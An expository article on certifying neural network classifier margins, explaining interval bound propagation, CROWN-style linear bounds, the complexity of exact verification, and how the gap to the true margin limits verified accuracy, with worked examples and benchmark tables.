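# Linear lower bounds on classifier margins: how tightness decides what can be certified

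## What is a certified margin?

A certified margin is a guaranteed lower bound on how much a classifier's score for the correct class exceeds its score for another class under small changes to the input. Such guarantees are of interest because of adversarial examples, which differ so little from an ordinary image that a person may see no change, but which a neural network assigns to a different class. A positive certified margin against every other class rules out adversarial examples around one input, up to a stated size of change. Finding the exact smallest margin usually takes too much computation for a large network, so verification programs, or verifiers, compute a lower bound on it instead. The closer this bound is to the exact value, the more useful it is.

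### Logits, perturbations and the true margin

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases and, in all but the last layer, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. Verification research deals mostly with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons the whole network is a linear function of its input plus a constant, so everything nonlinear about it comes from the switching. A small example from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses three ReLU neurons to compute the larger of two numbers:

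max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term supplies the excess of x₁ over x₂ when there is one.

The final layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Many classifiers also pass the logits through the softmax function, which converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so a verifier can ignore it and compare logits directly. Write z_y(x) for the logit of the true class y at an input x, and z_j(x) for the logit of some other class j. The margin against class j is the difference

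m_j(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x)

and it is positive exactly when y outscores j. A classifier of the ten handwritten digits has nine margins at every input, one for each wrong digit.

A claim that a prediction survives small changes has to define which changes count as small. The perturbation set contains every altered input x′ under consideration, usually all those within a distance ε, the radius, of the original. Two distances are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can give very different numbers for the same alteration. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 pixels) with brightness between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 allows every pixel to change by 0.1 at once, which puts the altered image at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A radius therefore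 means little without a stated distance. Neither distance matches human perception well. An image shifted sideways by two pixels looks the same to a person but may lie far outside the set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defends these sets on the more modest ground that they make the adversary's power explicit and reproducible.

The true margin against class j is the smallest value that the margin takes anywhere in the perturbation set:

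m* = minimum of z_y(x′) − z_j(x′) over all x′ in the perturbation set

The minimum exists because a ReLU network is continuous and the set is closed and bounded. If m* is positive for every other class j, the prediction cannot change. At any x′ in the set, each margin is at least its minimum, so z_y(x′) exceeds every other logit and the classifier outputs y. If m* is negative for some j, the set contains an input at which j outscores y, and that input is misclassified. A true margin of exactly zero means a tie, which the classifier must break by some convention. In Bollig's definition, the class with the lowest number wins.

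Some authors measure the margin from the predicted class instead of the true class. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) does this, and calls a network robust at an input when the smallest such margin over the neighbourhood is positive. The two definitions agree when the classifier labels the input correctly, but when it doesn't, a positive minimum shows only that the classifier makes the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood.

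### Attacks, proofs and verdicts

An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that the classifier gets wrong. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input a small step in a direction that increases the classifier's loss, pulls the result back into the perturbation set if it has left, and repeats, often from several random starting points. The margin at the final input x′ is an upper bound on the true margin, which is the minimum over the whole set. If this upper bound is negative, x′ is an adversarial example. If it is positive, the true margin may still be negative, because the search may have missed the worst input. Zhao notes that a model can look robust merely because the attack was weak or because the network's gradients gave the attack poor directions.

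More searching by an attack cannot prove that the true margin m* is positive, because the attack evaluates the network at finitely many points and the perturbation set contains infinitely many. A proof must cover all of them, which requires a number L with L ≤ m*. This number is the certified lower bound, and if it is positive, so is m*.

Suppose the margin at the original image is 2.0, the best attack brings it down to 0.3, and a verifier proves a lower bound of −0.4. The true margin then lies between −0.4 and 0.3, so it could have either sign. The lower bound is valid but too weak to rule out an adversarial example, and its negative sign is not evidence that one exists. A better verifier might raise the bound to 0.1, or a better attack might find an input with margin −0.2, but both cannot happen because the true margin must lie between the two bounds.

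A verifier can return one of three verdicts on an input. It reports *certified* when the lower bound is positive for every other class, *refuted* when it has found an input in the perturbation set that the network misclassifies, and *unknown* otherwise. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always returns *certified* or *refuted* given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned *unknown* would be sound. Salman and colleagues divide verifiers by completeness into exact ones that need exponential time and relaxed ones that are efficient but incomplete. In practice the division is less sharp, because a complete verifier that runs out of time also has to report *unknown*.

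The scoring of the field's annual contest suggests how researchers weigh these verdicts. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe each test instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as it earns for fifteen correct ones. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input for the organisers to run through the network. The rule makes sense because checking a counterexample takes one evaluation of the network, whereas confirming that none exists is harder.

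### Why the difference must be bounded directly

Bounding the two logits separately over the perturbation set, then subtracting the upper bound on z_j from the lower bound on z_y, gives a sound lower bound on the margin. This bound can be very loose, even when the bounds on the individual logits are exact.

Suppose a classifier has a single input x in [−1, 1]. The logit of the true class is 2x + 1 and the logit of the other class is 2x. Their difference is 1 at every x, so the true margin is 1 and the prediction never changes. The first logit ranges from −1 to 3 and the second from −2 to 2. Subtracting the highest value of the second from the lowest value of the first gives a bound of −1 − 2 = −3. This is 4 below the true margin, even though both ranges are exact, because the first logit reaches its minimum at x = −1 and the second reaches its maximum at x = 1. On a smaller interval [−r,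 r], the same method gives 1 − 4r, which is positive only for r below 0.25, even though the prediction is safe for every r.

The minimum of the difference between two functions is at least the first function's minimum minus the second's maximum, with equality only if a single input attains both extremes. In a trained network, the logits of all classes depend on the same neurons in the previous layer and often rise and fall together, but bounding each logit separately ignores this shared movement.

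The remedy takes almost no extra work. Since the last layer is linear, a verifier can subtract the weights and bias of class j from those of class y and treat the result as a new network with one output, the margin. In the example, the weights are 2 and 2 and the biases are 1 and 0, so the new output is 0·x + 1 and its minimum is 1. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used method for computing such bounds. In the main text, CROWN certifies an input when the lower bound on the predicted class's logit exceeds the upper bound on the rival's, but a footnote adds that bounding the difference between the two logits improves the result. Salman and colleagues include the subtraction in their statement of the problem. The verifier must compute a separate bound for each rival class, which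 means nine bounds for ten digits.

### How hard the exact answer is

Verifiers bound m* instead of computing it because deciding its sign exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The question to decide is whether the perturbation set contains an input at which some class j scores at least as high as y. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in the class.

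The most careful proof is in Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which repairs flaws in earlier arguments. They ask whether a network has an input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and whose output satisfies another. An ℓ∞ perturbation set can be written as two inequalities for each input coordinate, and "the margin is at most zero" is one inequality on the output.

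To show that the problem is in NP, one needs a short proof of each "yes" answer. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of on and off neurons rather than the bad input itself, because the input's coordinates are real numbers and the earlier argument gave no limit on how many digits they might need. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and the remaining question is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The difficulty is in choosing the pattern, since there are about a million patterns with 20 ReLU neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ with 300. The problem therefore becomes tractable, in the theoretical sense, if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

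The proof that the problem is as hard as any in NP works by translating logical formulas into networks. The formulas are lists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause is a classic NP-complete problem. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for "false" and 1 for "true". Two ReLU neurons compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and negative everywhere between. For each clause, further neurons compute a number that never exceeds 1 and that, when every input is 0 or 1, equals 1 exactly when the clause is satisfied. The margin is then defined as the number of clauses minus the sum of all the variable and clause outputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only at an input that encodes a satisfying assignment. The true margin is therefore positive exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast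 method for finding its sign would also quickly determine whether a formula can be satisfied.

Restricting the network's shape hardly makes the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that it stays NP-hard with only one layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide, where the difficulty comes from depth.

The P versus NP question is whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, and it was still open in December 2026. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a Computational Complexity blog post for newcomers to the question, puts the number of equivalent problems in the tens of thousands. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists. Basu and Sabin (2026) add in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that even a proof that one exists might not provide a method fast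 enough to use.

For large networks, this means that no known exact method runs in a manageable time in every case. In the worst case, each extra neuron that some allowed inputs switch on and others switch off can double the work. But particular networks can be much easier. Salman and colleagues note that one exact verifier ran quickly on networks trained with a certification method in mind and far more slowly on normally trained ones. The early exact solver Reluplex could need several hours for a single input to a network of 300 neurons. CROWN is not exact, because it replaces each ReLU with straight lines, but Zhang and colleagues used it to compute a certified lower bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

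## How is a linear lower bound on the margin computed?

The margin of a ReLU network is hard to minimise because neurons can switch between on and off inside the perturbation set. CROWN and related methods replace every ReLU that might switch with a straight line, chosen so that the replacement cannot raise the margin. This leaves an affine function of the input, and a short formula gives its minimum over the perturbation set. That minimum is the certified lower bound L.

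A classifier with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show each step. Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, range over [−1, 1], so the perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The true class has the constant logit 2.5, and the other class has the logit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the margin is

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The two ReLUs add up to 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, depending on which neurons are on. None of these exceeds 2 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the sum equals 2 wherever x₁ = 1. The true margin is therefore 0.5, so no allowed change to the input can flip the prediction.

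### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to bound this margin is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries the lowest and highest possible value of every neuron forward through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rules. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b, it is convenient to describe the incoming intervals by their midpoints μ and half-widths ρ. The outgoing intervals then have

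midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|ρ

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, z₁ and z₂ each range over [−2, 2], so each ReLU ranges over [0, 2], and IBP computes the interval [0, 4] for their sum. IBP therefore gives a margin of at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is 2 below the true margin. The interval for each individual neuron is exact, but ReLU(z₁) reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and ReLU(z₂) only at (1, −1). An interval does not record which input produced its endpoints, so IBP adds two maxima that cannot occur together.

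Merging the last linear layer with the margin can also help IBP. Gowal and colleagues do this to remove one round of interval arithmetic. The merging makes no difference here because one of the two logits is constant.

### Replacing each ReLU with a line

A tighter method tracks how each neuron depends on the network's input. It needs pre-activation bounds for every neuron, which are numbers l and u such that the neuron's input z stays between them over the whole perturbation set. We assume for now that these bounds are known.

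The neurons fall into three groups according to their bounds. A neuron with l ≥ 0 is always on and outputs z, while one with u ≤ 0 is always off and outputs 0. Both are stable, so the verifier can replace their ReLUs exactly with lines. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable. No single line matches its ReLU over the whole range, so the verifier uses one line above the ReLU and another below it.

The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), is the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). It lies above the graph because the ReLU bends upward. The lower line is αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. When z is positive, αz is at most z, and when z is negative, αz is at most 0, so the line never rises above the ReLU. Every α in this range gives a sound bound, but some bounds are tighter than others.

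To bound the margin from below, the verifier replaces the ReLU with a line that cannot raise the margin. If the coefficient a that multiplies the neuron's output in the margin is positive, the line must not go above the ReLU. If a is negative, the line must not go below the ReLU, because a larger output then lowers the margin.

| Neuron | Pre-activation bounds | Line if a ≥ 0 | Line if a < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
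| Always on | l ≥ 0 | z | z |
| Always off | u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | αz | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

"Unstable" describes the computed bounds, and looser bounds can make a neuron count as unstable even though no allowed input ever switches it.

### Carrying the margin back to the input

In the example, both neurons are unstable with l = −2 and u = 2, so each chord is z/2 + 1. Both outputs enter the margin with coefficient −1, so the verifier uses the chord for each:

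m(x) ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2

Now it substitutes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The two chords together equal x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels, and the bound becomes

m(x) ≥ 0.5 − x₁

The linear lower bound has a minimum of −0.5, at x₁ = 1. This is 1 higher than the IBP bound because the linear expressions retain the fact that x₂ cannot raise both neurons at once, which lets its terms cancel. The bound is still 1 below the true margin, so the verifier fails to certify a safe prediction. The slope α does not affect the bound here because neither coefficient is positive.

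A deeper network requires the same two moves at every layer: replace the ReLUs with lines, then substitute the formula for their inputs. Suppose the network has K hidden layers. Layer k computes z_k = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k and then h_k = ReLU(z_k), starting from h_0 = x. With the last layer merged in, the margin has the form c·h_K + d. The backward pass maintains a vector of coefficients a_k and a constant g_k such that, at every allowed input,

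m(x) ≥ a_k·h_k + g_k

It starts with a_K = c and g_K = d, where the two sides are equal. To move from layer k to layer k − 1, the verifier does the following:

1. For each neuron i in layer k, take the line from the table that fits its bounds and the sign of its coefficient a_{k,i}. Write this line as s_i z + t_i.
2. Multiply each coefficient by the slope of its line, p_i = a_{k,i} s_i, to get coefficients on the inputs z_k.
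3. Substitute W_k h_{k−1} + b_k for z_k, which gives

a_{k−1} = W_kᵀ p

g_{k−1} = g_k + p·b_k + Σ_i a_{k,i} t_i

Here W_kᵀ is the transpose of W_k, with rows and columns exchanged. In the example, c = (−1, −1) and d = 2.5, and both lines have slope ½ and constant 1. This gives p = (−½, −½), a_0 = (−1, 0) and g_0 = 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. The resulting function is again 0.5 − x₁.

Only step 1 can loosen the bound, and it can only lower the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds after each layer. The choice between a neuron's chord and its lower line depends on the sign of its accumulated coefficient, which combines the effects of all later layers. The bound for one rival class can therefore use the chord while the bound for another uses the lower line for the same neuron. Salman and colleagues caution against reading the sign off a single weight.

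This procedure closely resembles backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradient, which also sends coefficients backward, multiplying by 1 at a neuron that is on and by 0 at one that is off. The gradient describes the network near a single input, while the bounding pass uses intermediate slopes at unstable neurons to get an inequality that holds throughout the perturbation set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one bounding pass takes about as long as one gradient pass.

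When the backward pass reaches the input, the verifier has m(x) ≥ a_0·x + g_0 and must find the lowest value of the right-hand side. If the perturbation set contains all inputs within ℓp distance ε of the original input x₀, that value is

L = a_0·x₀ + g_0 − ε‖a_0‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The dual norm ‖a_0‖_q is the most the affine function can fall per unit of allowed change. For an ℓ∞ set, q = 1 and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the worst change shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the function. For an ℓ2 set, q = 2 and the dual norm is the ordinary length of a_0, because the worst change points directly opposite a_0. In the example, x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 1 and a_0 = (−1, 0), so L = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

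For a box whose sides differ in length, Li and colleagues set each coordinate with a positive coefficient to its lowest allowed value and each with a negative coefficient to its highest. Such boxes arise, for instance, when some pixels in an image are so bright that adding ε would take them past the maximum brightness. None of these formulas requires an optimisation solver.

Zhang and colleagues use a binary search to find the certified radius, the largest ε with a positive bound. They pick a radius, run the whole computation, and then raise the radius if L is positive or lower it if L is negative. They can't just set L to zero and solve for ε, because changing ε also changes the pre-activation bounds, and with them the lines, a_0, and g_0.

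### Bounds for the earlier layers

The remaining step is to find the pre-activation bounds. This is easy in the first hidden layer, where each neuron's input is an affine function of x and the dual-norm formula gives its exact range. The bounds of −2 and 2 in the example come from this formula. The input to a second-layer neuron depends on the ReLUs of the first layer, so finding its exact range is again a hard problem of the kind the method was meant to avoid.

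*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) bounds a neuron's input by treating it as if it were the margin. The verifier sets c to the neuron's row of weights and d to its bias, then runs the backward pass from that neuron to the network's input. This gives the lower bound l. For the upper bound u, it swaps the two columns of the table, using the chord where a coefficient is positive and αz where it is negative. Once every neuron in the second layer has bounds, these bounds determine which lines to use there, and the verifier can begin on the third layer. It continues layer by layer and bounds the margin last.

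IBP could compute all these bounds with less computation, and the result would still be sound, but wider bounds give looser lines. Suppose the example network had another layer, containing a neuron with input v = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). IBP places v between −1.5 and 2.5. The backward pass raises the lower end to −0.5 and, with α = 0, leaves the upper end at 2.5. At v = 0, where the ReLU's output is 0, the chord has height 0.94 for the IBP range and 0.42 for the tighter range. This difference carries into the bounds of any later layer that uses the chord.

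The extra passes account for most of the running time. For a network with m layers of n neurons each and n outputs, Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's running time as O(m²n³). Bounding all the neurons of one layer together requires carrying an n-by-n matrix of coefficients backward, and multiplying it by a layer's weights takes on the order of n³ operations. Layer k needs about k such multiplications, so the total over all m layers is proportional to m²n³. If the time grows at exactly this rate, doubling the depth multiplies it by four and doubling the width by eight. The final pass for one margin carries a single row of coefficients and takes only about mn² operations.

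This takes much more computation than IBP but far less than the exponential worst case of an exact method. For ℓ∞ changes, CROWN took an average of 3.6 seconds per image on one processor core for a four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, and 49 seconds for a six-layer network with 2,048 neurons per layer.

Current programs combine the two approaches to save work. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, present a C++ program that first runs IBP over the whole network. Tighter bounds would not change the line for a neuron that IBP has shown to be stable, so Luna runs backward passes only for the other neurons. It also skips these passes for any layer whose interval bounds are known to be exact, such as the first linear layer. A final backward pass then starts from the margin. Luna can also run CROWN-IBP, a faster but less precise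 variant that omits all the intermediate passes and uses the IBP bounds instead.

IBP fits the same scheme. Salman and colleagues point out that a backward pass can stop after any number of layers, instead of continuing to the input, and take the worst case over the intervals computed there. Stopping after one layer gives IBP, and going further preserves more of the dependence between neurons but takes more computation.

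Carrying the backward pass all the way to the input usually gives the better bound, but not always. For example, if the margin is ReLU(z) and the input z ranges over [−1, 2], IBP gives the exact minimum, 0, while a backward pass with α = 1 replaces the ReLU with z and gives −1. Both are valid lower bounds, so a verifier that computes both can keep the larger.

### One scheme, several methods

Several groups arrived at this scheme independently between 2017 and 2019. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Their program lets the output of an unstable ReLU lie anywhere in the triangle between the chord and the ReLU's graph. Every linear program has a dual, a companion maximisation problem, and any allowed solution of the dual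 gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that a backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such solutions, with one free number α per unstable neuron. They fixed α at u/(u − l), the slope of the chord. Weng and colleagues obtained the same procedure, which they named Fast-Lin, by placing each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of that slope. Because the lines are parallel, the upper and lower bounds have the same coefficients on the input, so a single set of matrix products is enough for both.

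CROWN dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. It sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the published timings, it took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin. DeepPoly, which came from program analysis research, uses the same lines as CROWN and gives numerically identical bounds, according to Salman and colleagues. They find the same equivalence between Fast-Lin and DeepPoly's predecessor, DeepZ, and show that Wong and Kolter's backward pass reproduces either Fast-Lin or CROWN, depending on the α chosen for each neuron. The methods differ in their derivations and lower lines but share the chord and the backward substitution.

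The scheme also works for activation functions other than ReLU, since it needs only a line above and a line below each nonlinear function. Zhang and colleagues construct these lines for the S-shaped functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan. Where the curve bends downward, a chord serves as the lower line and a tangent as the upper line, and the two swap where it bends upward. If the input range includes both kinds of bend, each line passes through one end of the curve and is tangent to it on the other side of zero. Networks with these functions took about 20% longer to bound than ReLU networks.

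The α,β-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues describe applies the same idea to any calculation built from operations with known linear bounds, including multiplication, division and the sine function. The network can also branch, as in a residual network, where a layer's output both passes through later layers and skips past them. The backward pass adds the coefficients from each path before continuing back through the layer where the paths began.

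## What does the gap to the true margin decide?

The gap is the amount by which a certified lower bound L falls short of the true margin m*, so

L = m* − gap

A verifier certifies a margin when L is positive, which happens exactly when the gap is smaller than the true margin. If the true margin is 3 and the gap is 1, the bound is 2 and the margin is certified. In the two-neuron example, the true margin is only 0.5 and CROWN's gap is 1, so the bound is −0.5 and the verifier returns *unknown*. A large gap can prevent certification, but it never produces a false certificate.

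### From one input to a test set

Each rival class has its own bound with its own gap, and the verifier can certify an image only if every bound is above zero. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For one image of an 8, a loose relaxation gave bounds between 0.14 and 0.52 for eight of the nine rival digits, but −0.04 for the digit 2, so the verifier could not certify the image. A tighter version of the relaxation raised that bound to 0.18, and the verifier certified the image.

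A test set's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs whose margins all stay positive throughout the perturbation set. Verified accuracy is lower by the share of inputs that are robust but whose gap, for some rival class, is at least as large as the true margin.

Suppose that each image has only one rival class, that 80% of the test images are robust, and that their true margins are spread evenly from 0 to 4. With a gap of 1 on every image, the verifier fails to certify the quarter of robust images whose margins are at most 1. Verified accuracy is then 60% instead of 80%. Halving the gap would raise it to 70%. A given gap lowers verified accuracy more when more of the robust images have small margins. If half of them had margins below 1, a gap of 1 would cut verified accuracy to 40%, and if none did, it would stay at 80%.

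Low verified accuracy can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the bounds are loose. An attack helps tell the two apart. As Maleki and Adibi point out, the true robust accuracy lies between the verified accuracy and the share of inputs that survive the attack.

Verifiers can also be combined, since a certificate from any sound verifier is valid. In one of Maleki and Adibi's MNIST experiments, a slow, tight verifier certified 22% of the images on its own. Running a fast, loose verifier first, and the slow one only on the remaining images, raised the share to 36% and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. Part of the gain came about because the slow solver often failed to converge. The attack showed that at most 48% of the images could be certified.

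### From margin to radius

The gap also shortens the certified radius. If both inputs in the two-neuron example range over [−ε, ε] instead of [−1, 1], the two ReLUs add up to at most 2ε, so the true margin is 2.5 − 2ε. The pre-activation bounds become −2ε and 2ε, and each chord becomes z/2 + ε. CROWN's linear lower bound is 2.5 − 2ε − x₁, whose minimum is 2.5 − 3ε. IBP adds the ReLUs' separate maxima, 2ε each, and gets 2.5 − 4ε.

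| Radius ε | True margin | CROWN bound | IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 | −2.5 |

The true margin reaches zero at a radius of 1.25, the CROWN bound at about 0.83, and the IBP bound at 0.625. So CROWN certifies two thirds of the true radius and IBP half of it. At any radius between 0.83 and 1.25, the prediction is safe but CROWN cannot certify it.

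The loss of radius depends on both the gap and how steeply the bound falls. For the same gap, a steeper bound loses less radius. At ε = 1.25 the true margin is zero, so CROWN's bound is minus its gap, or −1.25. The bound changes by 3 per unit of radius, so the radius has to shrink by 1.25/3, or about 0.42, before the bound gets back to zero.

In this example the gap grows in proportion to the radius, because both neurons are unstable at every radius above zero. In a larger network, increasing the radius also makes more neurons unstable, which adds to the gap.

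Salman and colleagues compared the certified radius with the radius at which PGD succeeded on ten MNIST images. The PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound. These ratios may overstate the gap between the certified and true radii, because the true radius can be smaller than the one PGD found.

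### Measuring the gap

Computing the gap is as hard as computing the true margin, since adding the gap to L gives m*. In practice, researchers usually estimate it with an attack. If U is the attack upper bound, then

U − L = (U − m*) + (m* − L)

The difference U − L between the margin an attack finds and the certified lower bound is the sum of the gap and the attack's error, so it is never smaller than the gap. If the attack finds a margin of 0.3 and the certified bound is −0.4, the gap is at most 0.7. If the true margin were 0.1, the gap would be 0.5 and the attack's error would be 0.2.

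The PGD attack's error is not always small. *E-Globe* (2026) compares upper bounds on the margin for the first 100 images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. PGD took about 0.002 seconds per image, but its bounds often had optimality gaps above 0.2. A slower method based on nonlinear programming reduced the gaps to below 0.005.

*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) uses an alternative that takes little computation. It runs the real network on the input where the linear lower bound reaches its minimum, L, and subtracts L from the resulting margin. In the two-neuron example with ε = 1, the linear bound 0.5 − x₁ is lowest at x₁ = 1, where it equals −0.5. The network's margin there is 0.5, so the result is 1, which here is exactly the gap. In general the result may be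 too large, because the chosen input need not be the worst one for the real network. However, a result of zero proves that the bound is exact, since the true margin lies between L and the margin at that input.

On small networks, an exact solver can find the true margin. *E-Globe* uses one on ten MNIST images and reports that the gaps of CROWN-IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN grow substantially between ℓ∞ radii of 0.01 and 0.1. Even on small networks, though, exact solvers can run out of time. Salman and colleagues allowed theirs an hour per image on two MNIST networks with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the results were as follows:

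| Training method | Survive PGD | Certified by exact solver | Certified by Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 84% | 66% | 29% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 87% | 86% | 82% |

The two networks look almost equally robust under attack, but the fast bound certifies 82% of the images on one and only 29% on the other, which was trained on adversarial examples. The exact solver certified 37 percentage points more of the images on the adversarially trained network, so at least that much of its shortfall comes from the gap between the bound and the true margin. The solver timed out on some images, so that network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 84%. On the other network the solver finished every image and found a true robust accuracy of 86%.

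### Comparing gaps between networks

A raw gap is measured in the same units as the logits, which are arbitrary. Multiplying every logit by 10 also multiplies the true margin, the certified bound and the gap by 10, but it doesn't change any prediction, verdict or certified radius. A gap of 5 on one network may therefore do less harm than a gap of 0.5 on another.

The same problem affects margins. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. *LiST* (2026) notes that dividing the logits by a number divides this constant by the same number. For ℓ2 changes, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives a certified radius equal to the margin at the original input divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. A margin of 2 with a constant of 1 guarantees a radius of 1.4, but a margin of 20 with a constant of 1,000 guarantees only 0.014. A large margin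 at the original input is therefore no evidence of robustness unless the constant is known.

Raw bounds are still comparable when two verifiers bound the same margin on the same network. The true margin is the same for both, so the difference between their bounds equals the difference between their gaps. At ε = 1 in the example, CROWN's bound is −0.5 and IBP's is −1.5, so CROWN's gap is smaller by 1, whatever the true margin is.

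Comparing networks requires a measure that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For a robust input, the most direct measure is the gap divided by the true margin, because the verifier certifies the input exactly when this ratio is below 1. In the example, CROWN's ratio is 1/3 at ε = 0.5 and 2 at ε = 1. Since the true margin is usually unknown, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) estimates IBP's gap from the lowest margin found by sampling, then divides it by the typical size of the network's margins.

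*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) instead divides the width of the exact output range by the width of the range that IBP computes. A ratio of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a ratio near 0 means that its bounds are very loose. In the example at ε = 1, the true margin ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, while IBP gives −1.5 to 2.5, so the ratio is one half. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) measures tightness without logits. It plots the share of test images that a method certifies at each radius and takes the area under the curve.

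### Verified accuracy on fixed networks

One can isolate the effect of tightness by changing only the verifier and keeping the network, images and radius fixed. The true robust accuracy stays the same, so any difference in verified accuracy comes from the bounds or from time limits. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for ℓ2 changes. Their method tracks how the neurons in a layer vary together, which their earlier SDP-CROWN does more coarsely. β-CROWN adds branch and bound to α-CROWN. The methods with branch and bound had a time limit of 150 seconds per instance.

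The table gives percentages of test images. "Ceiling" is the share that survives a PGD attack.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Correct without changes | Ceiling | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98.5 | 98 | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
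| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 60.5 | 53 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 81.5 | 84 | 84.5 |

On CNN-A-Adv4, verified accuracy for the same network ranges from 0.5% to 42%, depending on the verification method. The network misclassifies 39.5% of the images without any perturbation, and the attack succeeds on another 7.5%. The new method with branch and bound certifies 42%, which leaves 11% undecided. α-CROWN alone would leave 52.5% undecided.

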